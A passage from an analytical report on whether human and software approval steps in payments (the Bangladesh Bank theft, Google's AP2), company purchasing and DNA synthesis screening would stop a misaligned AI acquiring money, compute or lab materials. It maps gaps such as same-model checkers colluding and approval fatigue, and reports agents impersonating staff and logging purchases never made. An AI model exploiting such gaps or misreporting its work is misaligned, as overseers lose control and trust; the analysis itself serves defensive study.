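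Maker-checker guards against typing errors and thieves acting alone. It is less effective when the checker can rely only on what the maker's screen shows, or when an outsider obtains both logins.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, began sending payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of its dollars. They sent 35 orders, totalling $951 million, over SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The thieves used valid credentials, so the orders looked to the New York Fed as if they came from Bangladesh Bank's own staff. Any maker-checker rule at Bangladesh Bank, requiring one employee to approve a payment entered by another, therefore offered no protection.

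| What happened to the orders | Orders | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Fed held them back | 30 | $850 million |
| Other banks stopped the money on its way to Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| The money reached the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |

Reuters first reported that the New York Fed became suspicious because there were so many orders and because they went to private recipients, when a central bank mostly pays other banks. In July 2016, after an investigation, Reuters reported that the word "Jupiter" had led the Fed to examine the orders more closely. Some orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street, near Manila, and Jupiter was also part of the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran.

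The $20 million was for a Sri Lankan foundation, but the thieves misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh Bank about the spelling. A Sri Lankan bank reportedly also questioned the payment because it was so large.

Other banks thus saved $870 million, 91 per cent of what the thieves requested, by questioning the orders. Their software helped by matching a name against a sanctions list. But the match concerned Iranian shipping, so a person had to notice that the orders were odd for another reason.

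The barriers that stopped payments worked largely by luck. An AI system would spell "foundation" correctly, and few addresses contain the name of a sanctioned company. Large payments to strangers would still be suspicious, but software can check for those more reliably than people can. If the account could have paid only recipients on a fixed list that the thieves could not change, probably none of the 35 orders would have gone through.

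People who noticed a problem also could not always act on it. The New York Fed's questions reached Dhaka during the weekend, when the printer for SWIFT messages was also broken. By the time Bangladesh Bank asked New York to stop the payments, the Fed had closed for its own weekend. The stop request to the Philippines arrived on a public holiday. By the time the receiving bank read it on 9 February, its branch had already processed about $58 million in withdrawals.

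### Citigroup's $81 trillion

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion, about three-quarters of the world's annual economic output, instead of $280. The Financial Times, which revealed the mistake in February 2025, reported that the payment had got stuck after a sanctions check. An employee then entered it by hand on a rarely used backup screen and did not delete the fifteen zeros already filled in for the amount. A second employee assigned to check the entry approved it.

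About 90 minutes after the credit went through, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citi said a payment of that size could not have gone out.

The third employee caught the error while looking at the bank's accounts, not while approving the payment. As with Freund's discovery of the XZ backdoor, someone noticed an odd result after the approval had failed. This worked because the error was enormous and the money was still inside Citi. A cap on the amount field would have caught the error sooner than any of the three employees.

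Another Citi mistake suggests that more checkers might not have helped. In August 2020 the bank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, all wrongly believing that the software setting they had chosen would keep the loan principal inside the bank. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citi won the right to it only on appeal, in 2022.

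### Paying through an agent with the user present

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, writes that existing payment infrastructure "assumes a human is present at checkout". Most payment systems rely on this assumption, which fails when an AI agent shops for someone. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this problem, and has since given it to FIDO to turn into a standard.

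AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. Two are the shopping agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and a processor handles the payment for the merchant. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the user gives consent and which no language model may run.

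Suppose a user asks an agent to find a winter coat. If the user is present, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the basket and its price. The agent chooses one of the cards the credential provider offers and passes the details to the trusted surface, which shows them to the user. She approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

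The agent then takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token for this purchase. The merchant compares the signed checkout mandate with the basket it is about to sell, and its processor confirms that the token belongs to that basket. Both then issue receipts.

A code computed from the basket links the mandates, so the agent can't show the user one basket and buy another. If the price changes after she approves, the code no longer matches. SLSA's rule that someone must review later edits to a software change has the same purpose. Even an agent that tried to cheat would need the user to approve its purchase, although she may do so without reading the screen.

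### Paying through an agent with the user absent

A user who asks an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100 may be asleep when that happens. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before the user leaves. The user then approves a set of limits called open mandates, which are standing authorisations that name the agent's own cryptographic key. When the agent finds a purchase that fits these limits, it signs the final mandates with that key and presents them along with the open mandates.

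AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a worked example in which the limits let an agent pay one shop up to $200 and last for one hour. The agent signs a $199 card payment thirteen seconds after the limits are created.

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential provider | The payment and its limits | The price is no more than $200, the shop is on the list, the hour isn't over and the agent's key is the right one |
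| Merchant | The basket and its limits | The basket is the one it offered, and the limits allow everything in it |
| Payment processor | The token and a code for the basket | The token belongs to this basket |

Ordinary deterministic code has to make all these checks, even if the company running them uses a language model for other things. Such code refuses a $201 payment as reliably the thousandth time as the first. It should be much better than a person at checking any limit a user can write down.

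Payment limits can specify the permitted recipients and cards, a price range and the dates when payment is allowed. They can also let the agent pay repeatedly, say once a month up to twelve times, within a total budget. For checkout, Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* lists limits on which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy.

A user looking at the final basket might notice that the coat is a child's size, that it won't arrive until June, or that another shop sells it for $120. She could have ruled out some of these problems in advance if she had thought of them, but approval at checkout also lets her object to problems she did not foresee.

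Only the shopper knows why she wants the coat. The credential provider receives the price, the shop and a code in place of the basket's contents, and the merchant does not know what else she has bought. This protects her privacy, but it means the agent is the only participant in the purchase that can see the whole task.

The same gap matters more for a company that lets an agent pay an approved cloud provider up to $200 a month. The limit allows a server the agent rents for its own purposes as readily as one the company needs. It does cap the loss, unlike a manager who approves every bill without reading it. But a budget in AP2 counts only payments under one mandate, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to add up what the same AI model buys for all its users. Card networks might be able to do this, since payments from many banks and merchants pass through them.

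Under AP2, a merchant or credential provider can return an error that requires the user to approve the purchase herself, and a card issuer can demand extra proof of identity. But a merchant who suspects a mistake may not ask for the user's approval, because asking could lose the sale. A bank that would have to refund the payment has more reason to ask.

### Who holds the key

AP2's five roles don't guarantee separation of duties, because one company may play several or all of them. For example, the company that makes a shopping agent could also supply the card and run the screen where the user approves purchases. AP2 also allows a mandate to be signed with the agent provider's key instead of the user's, as in the worked example. The merchant then has to rely on the provider's word that the user agreed.

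Having one company run both the agent and the approval screen is convenient for users, who don't have to manage keys, and it doesn't let the agent sign the limits itself. The approval screen still has to be ordinary software. But a fault or break-in at that company could affect the agent and the check on it at once. If a bank or phone maker ran the approval screen instead, the two would be less likely to fail together.

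The limits can also contain mistakes. AP2's payment page defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, so 20000 means $200, yet an example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who read 20000 as dollars would turn a $200 limit into a $20,000 one. A user would probably notice at checkout that a coat was priced at $20,000, but people can miss even very large errors, as Citi's checker did with the $81 trillion.

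Card networks are building related systems. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has also given it to FIDO. Verifiable Intent produces evidence of what the user approved, which a card issuer or merchant can verify without relying on the agent company's logs. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. Either system could expose an agent that lied about its permission, but neither would help with an agent that had permission and used it for a purpose its user never imagined.

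### The banks that refused

In October 2026 several of the largest US financial firms said outside AI agents could not move their customers' money. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access while it worked out who is liable for payments agents authorise. It also said a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase told investors it would block agents from client accounts, citing the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

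The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position that week. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Schwab was blocking Meta's personal assistant Muse, launched in September, dozens of times a week. Approved services may still read customers' balances.

These refusals keep a human approval step in place for one of the most useful things an agent could do. They are a good example of an incidental barrier, because the banks' reasons include protecting their profits. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 per cent on those deposits would cost them $47 billion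 a year, close to half their combined earnings.

Banks are also genuinely worried about liability, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But the banks restrict agents partly to protect their profits on deposits, so this barrier may not last. Bank of America describes its restriction as temporary, and JPMorgan is blocking outside agents until it finishes its own tools for protecting customers. If one large bank found a profitable way to admit agents, the others would have a reason to follow.

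Banks can't always enforce a rule that a human must approve payments. *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* (CBS News, 23 October) reported that some banks have found agents operating inside accounts after customers handed over their usernames and passwords. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that speakers at a banking conference said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. An agent with the right password looks much like the customer, so some payments may already lack the human approval that Bank of America wants.

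Banks then changed their contracts. In November Citi amended its online user agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that other major banks have told customers they bear the loss if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. This gives customers a reason to be careful but banks less reason to question an odd payment. Questions from other banks saved most of the money in the Bangladesh Bank case.

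The banks are more cautious about outsiders' agents than about their own. At UBS, agents can trade and complete the money transfer once an adviser and a client have decided on a transaction, according to Cyprus Mail's *Major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic AI* (2026). Two people still agree to the transaction, but neither needs to carry out the transfer. BNY, a large US custody bank, has an agent that validates payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Validating those instructions is part of a checker's job.

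The refusals also have little effect on card payments, because an agent using AP2 gets a token from a credential provider and never has to log in to the customer's bank. Cards have spending limits, and a cardholder can dispute a charge, so this route is less dangerous than free access to an account. But a card would be enough for an AI to buy a modest amount of computing capacity.

### What payment law requires

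The European Union has the stricter rules. Its 2015 payment services directive, known as PSD2, requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments that the payer initiates. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the authentication to a specific amount and recipient, and show both to the payer. If either changes, the authentication becomes invalid.

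This seems to work against stolen cards. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud, as a share of payments, was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Some of that gap must exist because cross-border payments are riskier anyway. Authentication proves who approved a payment but not that they thought about it, so a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money will pass every test.

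AP2's human-present mode fits these rules fairly well if the payer's bank authenticates the payer or accepts another party's authentication. The payer sees the amount and the recipient and approves both with a fingerprint.

If the user is absent when the agent buys, her earlier approval fits the law poorly. She authenticated for any price up to $200, but the law requires a link to the $199 that the agent actually spent, which nobody knew when she approved. Agents could use some of the exemptions. A bank may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits, and for payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list. It may also skip it for payments of up to €500 that its fraud analysis rates as low risk, if its own fraud rates are low enough. Agent purchases might also be treated like subscriptions, where the payer authenticates once and the merchant then initiates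 each payment. But a shopping agent acts for the buyer, so it isn't clear that the merchant has initiated the payment.

In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payment services regulation to replace most of these rules. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept strong authentication and its link to an amount and a recipient, but would let both proofs of identity come from the same category if they were independent. For payments that merchants initiate, it required authentication when the payer first gives permission and let payers claim refunds afterwards. If agents' purchases came under that rule, payers would check each payment after it was made instead of before. A refund would return the payer's money, but it wouldn't undo anything an agent had already done with rented computers.

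European banks also have less freedom to refuse than American ones. PSD2 gives licensed payment companies the right to start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and a bank may block a company's access only for good reasons, such as evidence of fraud. A bank could not shut out an agent working through such a company merely for fear of losing deposits. The customer would still normally have to authenticate each payment, so European law protects human approval more directly than banks' commercial interests do in the United States.

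US federal law has no equivalent requirement for consumer payments. It mostly determines who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. A bank generally has to refund an unauthorised transfer, but not one made by someone the customer gave their card or login to, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person, and Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying. Banks are trying to settle the question in their own favour through their new contracts, but they may not always succeed, because the same law prevents consumers from signing away the rights it grants.

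Companies have more freedom than consumers, even in Europe. Regulators may exempt payments that a company sends through a dedicated connection to its bank from strong authentication, if they are satisfied that the connection is equally secure. Many businesses use such connections to pay suppliers in batches. The law might not require a person to confirm those payments when the money leaves, in which case the company's own rules determine whether anyone does.

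## Company purchasing

Purchasing would be the ordinary way for a misaligned AI working inside a company to get computing power, equipment and contractors. An honest supplier would deliver the goods and bill the company, so the AI would not have to steal anything. A company usually owes the money well before it pays a supplier, because someone agreed to the purchase weeks earlier.

### One order from request to invoice

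Suppose the forty servers that an AI agent requested in the earlier example cost $400,000. The request lists the item, the reason and the budget it will come from. Purchasing software then sends it to an approver based on the price. A team leader might be able to approve up to $5,000, a department head up to $50,000, and the finance director anything larger. The most expensive orders therefore go to the most senior people, who often know the least about what the purchase is for.

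If the supplier is new, someone confirms that it exists, that it isn't under sanctions and that the bank account on file belongs to it. Companies try not to give this job to the person who wants to make the purchase, because employees have long stolen from employers by inventing suppliers. The check would do little to stop an AI from buying real servers, since it could order them from a supplier the company already uses.

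A buyer then issues a purchase order, which commits the company to a quantity and a price. When the servers arrive, the warehouse counts them and records a receipt. The accounts department compares the order, the receipt and the invoice, a check known as the three-way match. If all three show 40 servers and the invoice has the agreed price, it goes forward for payment. If only 38 arrived, a clerk finds out why.

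Software does this comparison well, but it only finds mismatches between documents. If a company ordered forty servers that nobody needed, the documents would still match. The reason for the purchase comes up only at the start, when managers read the request.

Renting computing power instead of buying it removes another person who might notice an unusual purchase. A warehouse worker might ask about a delivery of forty crates of servers, but rented computing involves no delivery. The record of what the company received usually comes from the supplier's own meter.

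### What fraudsters need from other people

Dishonest employees have long tried to get past these controls, and their cases are the best evidence of how the controls perform against an insider. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds people committed against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

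| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three groups, so the larger groups took money faster rather than for longer. ACFE's explanation is that people working together can bypass controls more easily. This makes sense in purchasing, where a buyer and a warehouse clerk who are both in on the theft can make the order and the receipt match. But bigger thefts may also need more people. Split equally, the median two-person fraud yields $62,500 per person, barely more than a thief makes alone.

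The survey also can't measure how often the need for an accomplice prevents a fraud, which is the figure that matters most for AI takeover. Investigators report on the largest case they handled, so the survey leaves out clerks who gave up because no colleague would help.

Approvers discovered few of these frauds. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24 per cent of all the frauds, nearly twice as many as management review. Customers and suppliers sent most of the other tips that were not anonymous.

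These figures understate what managers do, because a manager who refuses a bad order stops the fraud before it becomes a case. Organisations with management review also had a median loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it, although careful companies probably differ in other ways too. Still, the figures suggest that much of a clerk's value lies outside their official task. A company that automates invoice matching may keep the same accuracy but lose a clerk who would have mentioned that the same supplier kept winning contracts.

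Most differences between an AI and a human fraudster make the AI harder to catch. According to ACFE, 84 per cent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means, which an AI diverting computing power would not do. Frauds by purchasing staff also usually need a corrupt outsider (83 per cent involved corruption, which includes bribes and kickbacks), but an AI buying real servers does not. A typical fraudster takes money for a year, giving colleagues many chances to notice, while an AI might need only one or two orders.

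The largest difference between a human thief and a misaligned AI is in how each could find accomplices. A human thief has to pick a colleague, risk a refusal and share the money. If a company uses the same AI model to request goods, approve requests and match invoices, a misaligned model could already fill all three roles. The instances of the model would not need a share of the money, and none of them would report the theft.

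Employers have some advantages over an AI that they lack over a clerk. They can record every message and command an agent produces and search the records later. An AI would also have trouble recruiting human accomplices, because a warehouse worker who gets a strange proposal from the purchasing software has no friendship with it to discourage him from reporting it. Both advantages depend on keeping some people in the process, to read the records or to receive the proposal.

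### Orders that no person approves

Shops have long let software reorder routine stock when it runs low, and many companies let software approve invoices that match the purchase order. Reliable public figures for the share of orders and invoices processed without a person are hard to find, and the companies best placed to collect them sell the software. Accounts by buyers are more useful, and one of the most detailed is about Walmart.

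*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, an article by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, some of them Walmart managers, reports that the retailer has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20 per cent of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, because hiring enough buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. Walmart used a chatbot made by a company called Pactum to negotiate with some of these suppliers, so in many cases the chatbot was doing work that no person had done before.

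Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, which covered purchases such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20 per cent, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on the spending involved. Later reports give savings of 3 per cent, but Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes that figure to Pactum, which sells the chatbot.

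Walmart has since expanded the software's role. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods "without human approval". At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates but a person approves the final agreement. In July 2026, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart as using Pactum's agents at scale for payment terms and discounts.

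These agents work under standing authorisations. According to ASCM, a supply chain association, Walmart's chatbot has precise limits on what it may concede. It can negotiate over shopping carts but can't decide that Walmart needs servers, so it would be of very little use to a misaligned AI. An agent that chooses what to buy and from whom would be much more useful.

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has given agents this freedom. SFist (2026) reported in April that the company had given an agent called Luna, which ran on a Claude model, a corporate credit card and told it to open a shop in San Francisco. Its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Luna found painters online. It also chose two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs.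 A single spending limit thus replaced the manager, the buyer and the supplier check for both contractors and goods.

At the company's café in Stockholm, the first person to see an order is the one who unpacks it. The café's AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs, and they set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its stranger purchases (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*), but they couldn't refuse the orders. Having people see orders only after delivery did little harm with napkins, but it would be a poor arrangement for equipment that is dangerous as soon as it arrives.

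Mona also posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the city's alcohol licensing department. People who approve outside requests can therefore no longer assume that the person named as the sender wrote them, even when the agent is only trying to get a café its licence.

An agent's records can be unreliable too. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter that presented one request as officially approved. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. If an agent like this recorded deliveries as well as orders, the three-way match would compare its mistakes with each other. Someone else, or a system that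 the agent can't edit, has to record the receipt.

Few companies are likely to copy Andon Labs soon. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running the vending machine, but that shops and cafés were messier. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that Luna's shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Poor results like these give companies a reason to keep human buyers only until an agent does better.

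### Project Vend

Andon Labs' first well-known experiment, Project Vend, tested whether one AI could supervise another's business decisions. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into discounts and free items.

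Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius received newer models, better tools and a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many, or roughly 89 per cent of the total. Claude Code's users approve a higher share of permission prompts, but those prompts are mostly for harmless commands. Claudius was asking to give up money, which Anthropic had appointed Cash to curb.

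Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. However, Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager.

People had to step in several times. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AIs were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. After a muddled vote on what to name the manager, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive, and the project's overseers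 had to reverse this.

The onion contract and the job offer each failed because a colleague who was not an approver happened to see the conversation and knew something relevant. In ACFE's terms these were tips, and they were possible because other people could read the shop's business conversations.

Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Anthropic had automated the approval of discounts and refunds but kept a human check on purchases.

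Anthropic attributes Cash's weakness as a manager partly to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing many of its blind spots. The company also suspects that training to be helpful made both agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash therefore often repeated Claudius's judgment. When the Wall Street Journal tested the shop in its newsroom, reporters convinced both agents that the board had suspended Cash's approval powers, according to To Vima. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 in three weeks.

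Newer models are probably harder to fool, as Vendo's response to the forged letter suggests. This would make an AI manager better at protecting a shop from its customers, but not necessarily from its own AI shopkeeper. Claudius tried to please people. If its goal had been to get computing power for itself, a manager running on the same model might have had the same goal, and greater intelligence would not have made that manager any more likely to refuse. A manager from another developer would be a better choice for guarding against the shopkeeper, though Project Vend did not try one.

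Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but those quotes were more realistic. A company could apply the same idea to purchasing by having ordinary software refuse any order that lacks a named budget, an existing supplier or a delivery address on file. Such rules don't share an AI model's blind spots, but a person outside the AI system would still have to decide whether the company needs forty servers, because the rules can't check that.

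## Laboratory and DNA orders

A misaligned AI that wanted a biological weapon, or any laboratory result its operators had not asked for, would need physical material and work, and people still supply much of both. Unlike most companies that sell servers, many companies that sell synthetic DNA ask what the customer wants it for, because a few of the sequences they could make come from dangerous pathogens or toxins.

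### From a design to a result

Suppose a university biologist uses an AI agent to design a gene for an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The design is only a text file until somebody makes the DNA, so the laboratory orders it online from a specialist supplier. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and a whole gene takes about a week.

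| Step | Who carries it out | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety approval | A committee at the university | Preventing accidents and infections |
| Purchase | Whoever controls the laboratory's account | Controlling spending |
| Sequence and customer screening | The supplier's software and, for flagged orders, an expert | Keeping dangerous DNA from people who might misuse it |
| Delivery | Staff at the university's address | Getting the tube to the right laboratory |
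| Experiment | A technician | Doing the manual work |

The biosafety committee considers which organisms the project uses, how the laboratory will contain them and whether the staff have the right training. In the United States, such a committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It approves the project as a whole, so one approval covers many later orders. These orders then go through the university's ordinary spending controls.

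Of these five steps, only screening exists mainly to stop deliberate misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), set common rules in 2009, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010. As another deliberate control, US law requires everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI security assessment (IFP, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*).

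The account, the delivery address and the technician are incidental barriers. Universities hire technicians to carry out experiments, but a technician who knows the project can also ask why a laboratory that studies plastics has started growing something else. However, the technician can't tell what sequence a tube of DNA contains by looking at it.

Screening was a response to human misuse, and AI has since become one of the main arguments for it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June calling for a law to require it. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA. Human approval of invoices has no comparable group of supporters. The signatories are mostly concerned about people who use AI to cause harm,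 but the same check would apply to an order from a misaligned AI.

### How a supplier handles a flagged order

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes screening as two checks. In the first, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to the harmful properties of controlled pathogens and toxins. Most orders pass without delay and without a person examining the sequence. If the software finds a match or near-match, it sends the order to an expert, often a bioinformatician on the supplier's staff.

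In the second check, the supplier confirms who the buyer is and where they work, and looks for them on lists of restricted parties. If the sequence is worrying, the supplier also checks whether the order fits a plausible scientific purpose and whether the laboratory has suitable facilities and permits. If the gene for the plastic-eating enzyme resembled part of a toxin, the expert might recognise this as harmless, or might write to the biologist to ask what the gene is for. The supplier can then fill the order, ask for changes or refuse it. US guidance from 2023 advised suppliers to refuse orders that still raised concerns and report them to the FBI, but NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) notes that no law required them to do either.

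ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises the US health department's guidance, which recommends that customers such as laboratories, as well as suppliers, verify each recipient and keep a record when they transfer such DNA.

Suppliers publish few figures on flagged orders. RAND reports that they currently reject fewer than one in 100,000 orders, and expects them to become more cautious once screening is a legal duty. People responsible for compliance at screening companies predicted to RAND that software would then flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders, and that reviewers would release 95 to 99 per cent of those.

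Out of 100,000 orders, then, experts would review between 500 and 4,000. RAND's combined estimate is that suppliers would refuse 10 to 110. RAND counts these refusals as false alarms because genuine attempts to buy dangerous DNA are so rare that nearly every refused customer would have a legitimate reason for ordering.

RAND assumes in its model that checking a flagged order costs €100, which comes to between €0.50 and €4 per order when spread over all orders. If reviewers release 95 to 99 per cent of flagged orders, checking costs €2,000 to €10,000 per refused order. RAND calls the €100 figure conservative and notes that some companies put the cost of checking a customer at $20.

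Reviewers would release nearly everything they see, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, which raises the same worry about approval fatigue. But some differences should help the DNA reviewer. Reviewing orders is the expert's own job and doesn't interrupt other work. Software has already removed at least 96 per cent of the orders, so a supplier that receives 1,000 a day would have 5 to 40 to review, which is few enough to read properly. The reviewer can also ask the customer a question and wait for the answer.

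The check is also well timed, because it comes before the supplier ships anything. Making a gene takes about a week, so someone who has second thoughts about an order has several days to cancel it. Physical security engineers recommend putting detection before delay in this way.

The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous orders reviewers would catch. Suppliers could find out by having someone place realistic test orders, and this is beginning to happen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for RAND's study. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. No comparable target exists for the managers who approve server purchases.

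To deter misuse, Monrad and colleagues also set a target that policies and public disclosures leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. This would also hinder an AI looking for the easiest route. But it limits what outsiders can learn about how well screening works, so customers and researchers have to rely more on whoever runs the tests.

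### Screening with fewer people

Suppliers have a strong reason to automate the remaining human work. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that screening software is fairly cheap, while review of flagged or ambiguous sequences generally needs highly skilled staff. Newer AI methods reduce the need for that review. The incentive to automate grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of screening an order stays roughly fixed and so becomes a larger share of its price.

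AI already does well at checking customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, passed about 90 per cent of the checks in a test when it had access to databases of publications and sanctions, compared with about 80 per cent for human screeners. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, even though a person still read the AI's report and made the final decision.

Gathering the information cost only about $0.23 of the $1.18, so most of the money paid for the screener's time. At the assumed wage of $54 an hour, a screener spent nearly 16 minutes on each customer under the old method and would spend about a minute under the new one. A minute may be enough to confirm that a customer is a well-known university. But spending a minute on each report, when nearly all of them are in order, makes approval fatigue more likely. A supplier could use part of the savings to have a screener spend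 an hour on each of the few doubtful customers.

Automated DNA screening is more independent of the agent it checks than the automated reviewers in coding tools, which may run on the same model as the agent. A DNA supplier is a separate company from the laboratory, and its sequence check compares an order with a list that people outside both organisations can maintain. A misaligned agent in the laboratory therefore wouldn't necessarily get help from the supplier's systems. Screening would become less independent if suppliers vetted customers and reviewed flagged orders with the same few AI models that their customers use to design experiments.

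Some laboratories don't need to order finished DNA because they own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes it on the spot. No expert at a supplier sees the request unless the machine's maker has arranged for it. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, new US rules require the machine to refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under tested conditions. Under these rules, benchtop synthesis keeps the deliberate check but still removes incidental barriers such as the delivery and the week's wait.

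### Laboratories that software runs

In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that clients send over the internet, and the clients get data back. Human scientists have used these laboratories for years, and AI models can now use them too.

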